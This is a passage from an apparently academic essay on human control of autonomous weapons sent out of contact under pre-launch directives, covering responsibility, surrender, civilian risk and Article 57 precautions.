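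*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and properly understood it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

If a commander signs a directive on Tuesday and a radar-hunting munition strikes on Thursday, the delay hardly affects tracing. The strike can still be traced to the commander's understanding of the munition and the mission at the time of signing, if that understanding was adequate. Tracing is more likely to fail because nobody understood enough. An engineer may know which signals the munition cannot tell apart, and the commander may know what is in the target area, without either knowing both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with aircraft that steer themselves away from collisions.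 Pilots should check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make this check possible. A directive can serve the same purpose if it gives the commander the engineer's knowledge before the commander signs it.

Tracking is much harder to preserve. The munition does track the commander's reasons on Tuesday, because different reasons would have led to a different directive and so to different behaviour. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require it to respond to the reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which presumably means the circumstances of the strike. If the radar's crew parks beside a clinic on Wednesday, there is a strong new reason to hold fire, but the munition flies on as before. The commander's reasons can also change while the valley stays the same, for example if the two governments agree a ceasefire on Wednesday night. Planners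 can load a map of known clinics or set an earlier expiry time, but each fix covers only the changes it was designed for.

Baum and colleagues distinguish between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as a driver's reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as the wish to get home safely. A self-driving car might respond to every proximal reason on the road and still fail to serve the distal one. Similarly, the munition could respond perfectly to each radar signal but not to the commander's wish to spare patients.

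Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or of legislators as well as the commander's, so a built-in block on firing near registered hospitals would count as tracking such reasons even if the commander never thought about hospitals. They also accept that a weapon under meaningful human control can serve a bad cause.

Tracing can therefore last for years, even when tracking fails within minutes of launch. The crash can be traced to the drunk driver, but nobody would say the driver had control of the car. A directive that secured only tracing would let a court question someone, but it would not make anyone in the valley safer.

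### Deciding about kinds of people

Some critics would object even to a directive that met both conditions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's complaint that autonomous weapons fail to respect basic human dignity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Asaro also wants a person to take a "near-time decision" to initiate each individual attack. A directive cannot provide that, because the person who issues it decides about kinds of people, such as the crew of any radar of a certain type, and not about particular individuals.

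Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) raises a similar objection. In a passage that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, he argues that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we fight, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has made a decision about the life of the person it hits.

A soldier looking through a rifle sight can spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill, perhaps because he is half-dressed or looks about seventeen. Planners cannot show that mercy to a particular man they have never thought about, even if, as a commander might argue, they decided in advance about everyone who fits the description. They can, however, exempt whole categories of people from attack.

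The usual reply is that ordinary weapons are no different. A response to Sparrow in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory and cannot support a moral difference. A gun crew that shells a wood at night, for example, does not know who is in it. Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, argues that a machine following its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces killing to checking whether the target is legitimate and leaves out the moral judgement about the value of a life. The lion comparison also seems to miss Sparrow's point, because his complaint is about the people who send the machine.

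Mines are a poor example for the defenders, because Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines for the same reason. Artillery is a harder case for him, because armies shell empty crossroads in case someone uses them, and few people regard this as an affront to dignity over and above the danger to civilians. He could say that the crew shelling the wood at least believes particular soldiers are there now, but that does not apply to the crossroads. If the objection is sound, it condemns a fair amount of ordinary warfare. It is stronger against a weapon that waits days for anyone who fits a description than against one that strikes a known position ten minutes after launch.

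Requiring a human decision each time may also lead to more deaths. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that responsibility should stay with the people who decide on force, but that commanders may also do wrong by refusing a machine that could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. Whether a particular machine would reduce that harm is an empirical question.

### Ulysses and the later self

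Directives also raise the older question of when an earlier decision should override a later one. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax, and ignore him if he begs to be untied. Philosophers call this precommitment. It seems reasonable because Ulysses knows the song will ruin his judgement, and because he is the one tied up.

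Medical directives are a harder case. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy her days. He thought that if she had signed a document before her illness refusing life-saving treatment should she become demented, doctors should respect it. Under a principle he called "precedent autonomy", competent people have the authority to shape their whole lives, including the parts they will no longer understand, according to their convictions about what makes a life good. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that Margo as she is now has an interest in going on living, and that healthy people are badly placed to know what life with dementia will be like for them. On this view, doctors should focus on the patient's present interests.

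Weapons reverse the situation of Ulysses. At the mast, he has lost his judgement. The commander on Thursday still has hers, and probably knows more than she did on Tuesday. Tuesday's decision wins only because her new orders cannot get through. Precommitment therefore gives no general reason to prefer the earlier decision, and if contact returns, she should normally be able to change it. (There are exceptions, such as a message that the enemy may have faked.)

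Dworkin's argument has the same problem as the medical analogy when the decision binds third parties, because authority over one's own life does not extend to a lorry driver who happens to pass the radar. Dresser's argument applies more easily, since it concerns whoever is present when the decision is carried out and what the earlier decision-maker could not have known.

Precommitment still works well for restraint. A commander who expects to be angry or under pressure later might forbid any strike within a kilometre of a village and ensure that nobody can loosen the limit during the mission. This puts the villagers at no extra risk from the weapon. It might endanger the commander's own soldiers if they need that strike, so even restraint needs a justification, but it is far easier to defend than a permission to kill that nobody can withdraw.

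### When the signatory takes the blame

Sparrow ends with a dilemma. If nobody is responsible for the deaths, using the weapon wrongs the people it kills. If armed forces simply assign responsibility to the commanding officer, they may punish the officer for an event beyond his or her control.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, calls the second outcome a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for failures of the wider system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that this is especially likely when a human "in the loop" only rubber-stamps what the machine proposes. Devitt's "cooked apples" are soldiers in this position who have lost all three of the conditions for responsibility.

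An officer who signs a directive can lack real control as easily as an operator with a stop button can. Suppose an officer signs a directive that the staff finished an hour before launch, the manufacturer has already fixed the target profile, and the officer would have lost the command by refusing. To judge whether the officer had real control, investigators would need to ask whether the officer could have refused or narrowed the mission, and whether the officer knew enough to see reasons for doing so.

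They would also need to look at everyone else involved. Baum and colleagues sort failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and different people may be responsible for each. For a weapon, the commander might have left something important out of the directive, engineers might have encoded it wrongly, the weapon might not have followed it, or staff might have ignored the records of an earlier mission. Separating these failures is fairer than blaming whoever signed the directive, but it also lets each person blame someone else, which is how Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that everyone will escape responsibility.

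### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They start from three jobs that people must always do. As "fail-safe actors", they stop malfunctions from turning into attacks on civilians or excessive harm. As "accountability attractors", they keep it possible to convict someone of a crime. As "moral agency enactors", they make sure that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property remain human decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

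1. A person selects and engages targets, and initiates every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

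By default, a person would have to choose the targets, as in the top two levels. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, supervision with a veto may be enough for a weapon that only defends against incoming objects in a well-structured setting. If people chose the targets during planning, an operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The same kind of approval could be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as some deserts or the high seas. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for more control.

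Control exercised entirely in advance belongs at the bottom of this scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it "boxed autonomy" and generally reject it, along with the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They grant that such control may work for targets that planners already know about and can map. They think it fails for targets of opportunity, especially when the weapon is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for radars for up to nine hours while their crews move them.

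Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that prior control can suffice only if the limits of space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a human operator. In their example, an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a line of tanks that the operator has already identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, but the operator has clearly chosen to destroy those tanks. They consider a Brimstone missile searching for targets inside a designated "kill box" a borderline case, and would not include it in the exception. Since the missile cannot loiter, its operator has to be convinced that there are valid targets in the box, but the missile still selects which ones to hit.

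A directive signed 48 hours before a radar-hunting mission would fail this test. Approval and supervision both need a working link, so where there is none, the model forbids nearly everything except the tightly limited strike. Oddly, it would require someone's approval for a weapon hunting submarines in an empty stretch of ocean, where few civilians could be at risk and signals may not reach the weapon. Yet it would require only a supervisor for a gun defending a ship against missiles, even though that person might have just a few seconds to react. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that speed can turn supervision into a formality, and people probably control such a gun mainly through the settings they chose beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figures for how small the area or how short the time must be, so states that adopted the model would have to work out these limits for each weapon.

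## Moral contingencies: events that a directive must foresee

A moral contingency is a possible event during a mission that would change what it is right to do, such as a radar crew parking beside a clinic. Whoever writes a directive has to foresee such events before launch and decide how the weapon will respond to each.

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed vessel to patrol a stretch of sea for 72 hours, out of contact with everyone. The commander has authorised it to attack only one class of enemy frigate. In an emergency, the vessel can break radio silence to call for help, but the call may not get through.

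This invented mission is a fairly easy case. Sparrow (2015) points out in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that fighting at sea often takes place far from civilian shipping, and that every ship has a distinctive sound that can help a machine tell warships from merchant ships. A good directive for a city would be harder to write, so planners who cannot write one for this patrol should not expect to succeed there.

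The vessel's right to attack anything is open to dispute. Under the law of naval warfare, only warships may carry out attacks. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports considerable opposition among experts updating a leading manual to counting some uncrewed vessels as warships. We assume here that this vessel qualifies.

### Six events and five responses

Planners can choose from five basic responses. The vessel can abort an attack that it has begun, hold its fire and keep watching, ask the commander by breaking radio silence, withdraw from the area, or proceed as authorised. Each has a moral cost, which depends on the event:

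| Event | Abort or hold | Ask | Withdraw | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frigate signals surrender | A crew that is pretending can fight again | The crew waits under threat for an answer that may never come | Nobody takes the crew prisoner, so they may rejoin the war | Kills people whom the law protects |
| Civilians arrive | The frigate may escape or use them as cover | The scene may change before an answer comes | The frigate is free to attack others | May kill the civilians |
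| A boat nearby is in distress | People may drown while the vessel watches | May bring rescuers, but also the enemy | People may drown without anyone knowing they are there | People may drown, or die in a battle around them |
| The vessel is damaged | A drifting armed vessel endangers whoever finds it | May lead the enemy to its weapons | Ships that relied on the patrol lose its protection | Faulty sensors may pick the wrong ship |
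| Identification is doubtful | A real frigate may go on to kill | The ship may be gone before anyone answers | Gives up the chance of a closer look | May sink a ship full of civilians |
| A ceasefire begins during the silence | If the war is still on, a lawful target escapes | A call for news may reveal the vessel | If the war is still on, leaves a gap in the defences | Kills people after the fighting has stopped, and may restart it |

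Every response in the table does some harm, so the planners have to compare harms. For some events, they can reduce the harm beforehand. For example, a damaged vessel could disarm itself before it drifts away. A 1907 treaty, which Sparrow cites, is a precedent for this. It bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour.

A ceasefire is the hardest event for the vessel to respond to, because the frigate looks and sounds the same in peace as in war. In June 1865, more than two months after General Lee's surrender, the Confederate raider *Shenandoah* was still burning American whaling ships in the Bering Sea. Her captain accepted that the war was over when a British ship gave him the news in August. Nobody can give an uncrewed vessel such news unless its designers have provided a way to do so. The commander's best protection is to have the directive expire early,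 especially if diplomats are already talking.

### The duty to accept surrender

People who surrender stop being lawful targets. Article 41 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 40 prohibits orders to leave no survivors. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, add that the protection is also part of customary law, and that killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime. The rule also has a practical justification, because surrender ends the fighting sooner and so saves lives on the winning side too, as Sparrow notes.

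Lawyers disagree about whether an offer of surrender takes effect when nobody is there to take prisoners. Under the US military's manual, it does so only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition. They argue that protection begins as soon as the intention to surrender is clear, and that a unit that cannot hold its prisoners must release them unharmed.

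An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to guard a surrendering frigate's crew. Under the American rule, its owners might argue that nobody can surrender to it, so it need not recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks this argument would defeat itself, because if nobody can surrender to the weapon, sending it on a long mission looks very much like ordering that there be no survivors.

### Why surrender is hard to recognise

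A machine that can find an enemy soldier may still fail to detect that he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands to surrender. Signals of surrender also vary between kinds of forces. Tank crews turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft have no agreed signal.

Even the white flag is ambiguous, because it traditionally signals a request for talks, not necessarily surrender. According to Jasutis and colleagues, some Argentine soldiers raised one at Goose Green, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers were killed by enemy fire when they went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. The incident is disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not.

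Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting, to place themselves under the enemy's control, and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably fail to see it. Someone faking surrender tries to look exactly the same. Computer vision has improved a great deal since he wrote in 2015, so detecting raised hands is now easier than judging sincerity, which is difficult even for people.

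The frigate's signals should be among the easier ones to recognize, since Sparrow considers machines reasonably competent at reading naval flags and lights. A ship traditionally surrenders by lowering its flag, but human crews have missed or ignored this signal. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Striking the Flag* quotes the captain of the Confederate ship *Alabama*, who said that a Union warship kept firing after he lowered his flag in 1864, when the ships were only 400 yards apart. A modern missile can strike from far too great a distance for anyone to see a flag. The directive would therefore have to make the vessel either come close enough to look, at some risk to itself, or listen for a surrender by radio.

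### What a cautious rule would cost

The planners could tell the vessel to hold fire at any sign of surrender. But Sparrow points out that the frigate's crew could then signal surrender whenever the vessel approached and resume fighting once it had gone. Feigning surrender like this is perfidy, the illegal abuse of the law's protections for military advantage, but without a recording nobody may ever find out. A crew that surrendered honestly could also return to the war, because he says they are entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no human unit comes to take them prisoner.

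Feigned surrenders also endanger people who later surrender sincerely. Jasutis and colleagues report that in the 2003 Iraq war, Iraqis who had pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering.

But accepting a false surrender harms an uncrewed vessel's navy less than it harmed the Marines. The navy may lose the vessel or its chance to sink the frigate, and the frigate may kill people later, but nobody dies in the act of accepting the surrender. This seems a good reason to require more caution of the vessel than of a frightened soldier.

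How accurate an autonomous weapon must be is a question of principle as well as engineering. Sparrow sets out three possible standards without choosing among them: what soldiers actually achieve in war, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfect accuracy. Someone who cares only about reducing total harm should accept a machine as soon as it matches real soldiers, but someone who thinks a surrendered sailor has a right to safety should ask for at least the second standard.

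He also considers a technical fix, an electronic beacon that troops could use to signal surrender to machines. Navies could plausibly fit beacons to ships, but militias are unlikely to carry them. The machine would still need to recognise every other way of surrendering, unless the beacon became the only valid one, in which case a crew whose beacon had burned could not surrender.

Ukraine uses drones in surrenders, but the process relies on people. Its drones broadcast recorded invitations to Russian soldiers, who then contact a hotline. According to Jasutis and colleagues, the hotline operators record the callers' details and pass them to special military units. A vessel that is out of contact cannot rely on a hotline to handle a surrender.

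### Surrender after launch

A heavyweight torpedo can take up to 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, since the person who fired had checked that it was a legitimate target. He describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash". A weapon on a "long leash" may travel or wait for a long time, or choose among targets that nobody selected at launch. A surrender between launch and strike is then much more likely, and no human has checked whether the ship it hits has surrendered.

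The frigate patrol is under loose control, although limiting it to a single class of target tightens that control a little. The commander could arguably accept the risk if it is small enough. But Sparrow suggests that if the duty to take precautions is owed to each person in danger, a low average risk may not fulfil it, because nobody has taken any care over this particular crew. He admits to being "conflicted", which seems reasonable. A low risk is better than a high one, but a crew that has lowered its flag has done all that the law requires.

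In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC takes a firmer line on weapons that target people directly. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on people who are surrendering. It regards warships as safer targets because a warship is much less likely than a requisitioned bus, for example, to have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. However, identifying a target as a warship does not establish whether it has surrendered.

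### How quickly an authorisation ages

Civilians may also arrive after the commander has checked the area. In an illustration with invented numbers, the area is empty at launch and civilian boats enter it independently, at a steady average rate of one every 20 hours. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is then exp(−*t*/20), which is 90 per cent after 2 hours, 30 per cent after 24 and 3 per cent after 72.

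The chance that a strike at the end of the patrol kills civilians is lower than 97 per cent, because a boat that enters may leave again or never come near the frigate. But by then the commander's observation that the area was empty is almost useless. To keep a 90 per cent chance that no boat has entered over the full 72 hours, the planners would need an area that a boat enters only about once every four weeks. Otherwise they must shorten the mission or rely on the vessel to check again before it fires.

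### How sure is sure enough

If the vessel checks for itself, the planners have to decide how certain its identification must be. Suppose they consider a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as a missed target, and count a missed target as one unit of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the ship in view is a lawful target. The expected harm is 99 × (1 − *p*) from firing and *p* from holding fire, so firing is better only when *p* is above 99 per cent. If they considered a wrongful strike only nine times as bad, the threshold would fall to 90 per cent.

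The threshold depends on how the planners weigh the lives of strangers against military gain, even though it may look like an engineering setting. If the commander does not choose the weights, an engineer will choose them by setting the threshold. People who believe that civilians have a right not to be attacked may reject any such weighing and treat the threshold as only one of several conditions for firing.

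The probability itself can mislead. Critics' core objection to autonomous weapons, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), is that they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. How reliable they are depends on what else is in the water as well as on the machine. For a third illustration, take a recogniser that correctly flags 99 per cent of the enemy frigates it meets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other ships. Suppose it examines 2,000 ships:

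- If half of them are frigates, it flags 990 frigates and 10 other ships, so it is right 99 per cent of the time when it reports a frigate.
- If one in twenty is a frigate, it flags 99 frigates and 19 other ships, so it is right only 84 per cent of the time.

The recogniser is the same in both cases, but the busier sea has more innocent ships for it to misidentify. To be right about 99 per cent of the ships it flags there, it could wrongly flag only one of the 1,900 other ships instead of 19. A navy that tested the recogniser on an equal mix of frigates and merchant ships could truthfully report 99 per cent and still leave the commander badly mistaken about the risk. The mix can also change during the patrol, for instance when a fishing fleet arrives.

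Adding sensors helps if their errors are independent, but not if the same decoy fools them all. Devitt recommends combining several kinds of evidence but warns that a creative enemy could plant false information in all of them at once.

### Harm by omission

A weapon can do serious harm without firing, as in Devitt's case of the stranded boat, so the directive for the frigate patrol needs an instruction about people in distress.

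*(No) Help in Sight* notes that the duty to help people in danger at sea is one of the oldest rules of maritime law. It is much less clear how a crewless ship could fulfil it. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* lists this among the problems that arise because legislators wrote most of the law for crewed ships. Such a ship without a crew cannot lift anyone out of the water or treat their injuries, but it might release a life raft or report their position.

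A report could reveal the vessel to the enemy. The planners could reduce this risk by fitting a buoy that starts transmitting an hour after the vessel has left. Some people might die in the cold water during the delay, but far fewer than if the vessel reported nothing. Most people think killing is worse than failing to rescue, and a navy may sometimes have good reason to keep its vessel hidden. But a failure to rescue is harder to excuse when helping is easier. If nobody considered fitting the buoy, the failure began at the planning stage.

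The vessel may also create the emergency, since a successful mission will probably leave sailors in the water. The customary rule that protects people who surrender also protects those left defenceless by shipwreck, so the directive must at least prevent any further attack on them. It should also cover other events after the strike, because these sailors are the people most likely to need help.

### Why no list is complete

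The table lists six events, but several can happen together. The frigate might surrender while a fishing boat is alongside and the patrol vessel's camera is damaged. Six events that may or may not occur give 64 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Planners can group many of these, since the patrol vessel should hold fire in most of them.

The frame problem is deeper, because planners have to work out in advance which facts will matter, when almost any fact might. Suppose there are far more people on the frigate's deck than usual. The crew might be preparing to surrender or holding a funeral, or they might have rescued refugees. An officer watching through binoculars would probably stop and wonder why. The autonomous vessel will count the people on deck only if somebody anticipated that the number might matter.

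An enemy who learns the rules can also deliberately create new events. Sparrow considers a rule under which machines attack only forces that are firing. He expects enemy troops to stop shooting whenever such a machine is near, a tactic that would be perfectly ethical. Other rules could lead to worse behaviour. If the vessel always holds fire near fishing boats, the frigate's captain has a reason to stay among them. If the vessel always approaches a distress call, someone can fake a call to lure it into a trap. An enemy can discover a rule more easily the more often a navy reuses it in new directives.

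### What restraint solves and when it does harm

Planners cannot list every reason not to fire, but they can list the conditions for firing and make the vessel hold fire in every other case. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) proposed a similar default for defensive systems. Under its proposal, where a human could react in time, the system should wait for a human decision until "imperative safety reasons" compel an automatic response, and it should never engage human targets on its own. On the frigate patrol, no human will make that decision, so waiting usually means letting the target go.

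This default solves much of the problem, because the planners no longer have to foresee the funeral or the refugees as long as a crowded deck falls outside the conditions for firing. Most of their oversights will then lead to missed targets instead of wrongful deaths. But the default does not prevent a wrongful attack after a ceasefire, or after a surrender that the vessel has failed to detect, because its sensors detect nothing outside the conditions for firing. For the same reason, an instruction to ask the commander in doubtful cases does not help when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment.

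Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Suppose the navy reassigns the vessel to escort a transport carrying 300 people. A ship that is probably, but not certainly, the enemy frigate turns towards the transport and fires. If the vessel holds fire, the people on the transport may die. They may be there because the navy promised them an escort, which makes it harder to excuse the vessel's inaction as merely a missed opportunity.

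The threshold should reflect this. If failing to stop the frigate is now ten times as bad, and a wrongful strike is as bad as before, the required probability falls from 99 per cent to about 91. A ship that is firing has also clearly not surrendered. Defence of others may therefore justify an exception to the default, limited to a ship that has fired on the transport and lasting only as long as the attack continues.

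Even this exception could go wrong if the vessel mistook a friendly warship shooting at a drone for an attacker, or if the enemy provoked that mistake. A navy that relies on an uncrewed escort to protect 300 people can usually send a crewed ship with them, or at least keep the escort close enough for someone on the transport to give it orders.

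## Which legal judgements can be made before launch

A commander who sends a weapon out of contact keeps all the legal duties of an attacker. Article 57 of the treaty *Additional Protocol I of 1977* lists the precautions attackers must take. The United States and some other military powers have not joined the treaty, but the ICRC treats these precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

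| Duty under Article 57 | Who owes it, according to the text | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Nobody named | None |
| Verify that the target is a military objective | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | "Everything feasible" |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | "All feasible precautions" |
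| Refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | None |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Nobody named | Only if the problem "becomes apparent" |
| Give effective advance warning | Nobody named | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar objectives | Nobody named | When a choice is possible |

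Three of these duties fall explicitly on planners and commanders, who can carry out at least part of each before launch. The drafters did not specify who has the duty to cancel an attack, but lawyers often take it to fall on whoever has the authority and practical ability to do so. In an ordinary air raid, that includes the pilot, who may see a school bus that the planners did not know about. Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, nobody can stop its attack.

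The duties apply in full to attacks that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, notes that this differs from "all feasible precautions", and lawyers usually read "reasonable" as slightly less demanding. The crewless frigate patrol described earlier would mostly fall under this looser standard.

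### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Objects that are not military by nature can therefore become military objectives. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

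Planners can verify an object's type in advance much more safely than they can verify how people are using it. A radar is military by nature and remains so, but a hotel occupied by troops becomes civilian again when they leave, and whether a bridge is a military objective depends on what the enemy intends to do with it. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The Geneva drafts once contained that restriction, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked states to put it back.

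A target could meet the restriction and still fail the second test. For example, a tank rusting in a scrapyard is military by nature, but an attacker would gain nothing by destroying it.

When a commander authorises attacks on a class of targets, the planners have to verify that any object in the area which fits the target profile would be a lawful target, and that the weapon will not react to anything else. In the ICRC's view, people who activate a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it are carrying out an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon happens to hit only tanks. So the planners need to study the area's ordinary traffic, such as delivery lorries and farm machinery, as carefully as they study the enemy.

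Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not serving a military purpose. Planners can apply this presumption before launch by leaving such buildings out of the target profile.

### Forecasting harm and advantage

The rule against excessive harm is fairly well suited to advance judgement because it concerns the harm an attacker expects and the advantage the attacker anticipates. Even a soldier looking at the target has to forecast both. The law requires these forecasts to be reasonable, and a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong.

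But planners need to know the place and time of a strike to forecast its harm and military advantage. The harm depends on who is nearby, and the ICRC adds that planners must also count indirect harm, however distant, if they could reasonably foresee it. For example, a strike that cuts a power line might stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water. The advantage depends on timing. Destroying a bridge might decide a battle, but it may achieve very little if the enemy column crossed an hour earlier.

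In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested that people decide in advance how much civilian harm they could accept in return for destroying each type of target, and set these ceilings conservatively. The weapon would estimate the likely harm at the time of the attack and hold fire if the estimate exceeded the ceiling. They left judgements of military advantage to people because they doubted that machines would soon be able to make them.

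This makes sense because the machine has more recent information and people are better at judging what is worth risking a life for. But each ceiling reflects the military advantage when it was set. A ceiling that is right while a radar threatens a bomber route is too high once the bombers have returned to base. Commanders can revise it while they have a link to the weapon, as Schmitt and Thurnher envisaged. Without a link, the directive has to give the ceiling an expiry time or lower it automatically as the reason for the mission weakens.

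The ICRC would probably regard even this as too mechanical. It says the legal definitions of civilians and military objectives require judgements about context and values that people cannot fully express in numbers. An estimate of how many people are within 50 metres may still help a commander who does not mistake it for the whole judgement.

### Choosing a weapon, an objective and a warning

Choosing the weapon is the legal duty that people can most fully carry out before launch, and the choice affects what they can do about all the others. A commander who selects a munition with a working communications link can still call off the attack, and choosing a smaller warhead reduces the harm from any mistake. The ICRC argues that when several autonomous weapons are available, attackers may have to choose one that a person can quickly deactivate.

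Attackers must also choose between objectives. If two radars cover the same air route and one stands in a village, the attacker should hit the other. A munition that dives at the first signal it receives doesn't make this choice, so planners must make it in advance, for instance by keeping the munition away from the village. They can do this only for radars they know about, because they can't compare the dangers of attacking two radars that have not yet arrived.

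Warnings are easy to give early, but they become less useful when the attacker doesn't know where or when the weapon will strike. It is harder for people to leave an entire district for three days than a named factory for an evening, and many of them will probably go home if nothing happens on the first day. Attackers may also omit a warning when circumstances do not permit one, for example because a radar crew would switch off and drive away. But the ICRC holds that attackers cannot use the nature of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for not giving a warning. If they could feasibly use another weapon that allows one, the law may require them to use it.

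### What is feasible when nobody can call the weapon back

A feasible precaution is one that is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When they joined the treaty, several states declared how they understood "feasible", and the legal database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces their declarations. Algeria referred to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Austria declared that the information "actually available" at the time of the decision is decisive. Belgium referred to the relevant information that was available at the time and that the commander could feasibly have obtained.

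These declarations protect commanders from being judged in hindsight. Suppose an officer signs a directive on Tuesday and the munition hits a radar beside a clinic on Thursday. A court that followed Austria's wording would presumably consider what the officer knew on Tuesday. Belgium's wording gives less protection to an officer who chose not to look for more information. But neither declaration settles whether the officer should have relied on two-day-old information.

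The duty to cancel an attack raises the same difficulty more sharply, because cancelling is impossible once the link to the weapon is lost. The ICRC rejects the argument that nobody can then breach the duty. A driver who removed the brakes from a car could make a similar argument about failing to stop. The ICRC also takes into account precautions that a different weapon or method would have made possible. On this reading, a commander who could have used a recallable weapon with little military disadvantage cannot excuse a failure to cancel on the ground that the weapon launched was out of reach.

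This seems the better reading, because otherwise attackers could escape the duty by buying weapons without radios. A weapon without a link can still be lawful under this reading, because military considerations count towards feasibility. Sometimes the only recallable alternative is a crewed aircraft that would have to fly through the defences it was attacking. The commander then has a real reason to give up the ability to cancel, and the directive should record that reason.

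The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack will not be sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. It also argues that a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Someone still has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough for the particular mission.

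Yet the ICRC does not require a live link in every case. Where effective supervision and timely intervention are not feasible, it would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. So its position leaves some room for control in advance, but only if people first try to keep control in real time.

The meaning of "becomes apparent" also matters for sensor data. A munition's camera might record a red cross on the roof beside the target when its software has no instruction about red crosses. One could argue that nothing has become apparent, since no person has seen the picture. On that view, the planners failed earlier, when they chose a weapon that could have recognised a protected building but did not program it to stop.

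### One attack or many

All these duties apply to "an attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. For a weapon that can strike several times, the definition does not settle whether each strike is an attack or the whole mission counts as one. It also does not settle whether the attack starts when someone activates the weapon or when a target triggers it.

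The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and it counts each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack. It chose activation because people must make the legal judgements, and this is the last moment when they can. It also cites the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several duties normally associated with attacks apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

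This has some odd consequences. If a munition circles for eight hours and runs out of fuel without harming anyone, it is hard to say when the attack took place. If someone steps on a mine in October, the attack would have been under way since the mine was laid in May. But the alternative, that an attack begins only when a target appears, is worse for holding people responsible. No human would be planning or deciding anything at that point, so it would be unclear who owed the duties that Article 57 assigns to planners.

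In a 2016 briefing paper for the campaign group Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes worried that if a single attack could be authorised over a wide area and a long period, commanders would make one general judgement where the law had required many specific ones. They argued that a machine should not move from one attack to the next without a human legal judgement about each.

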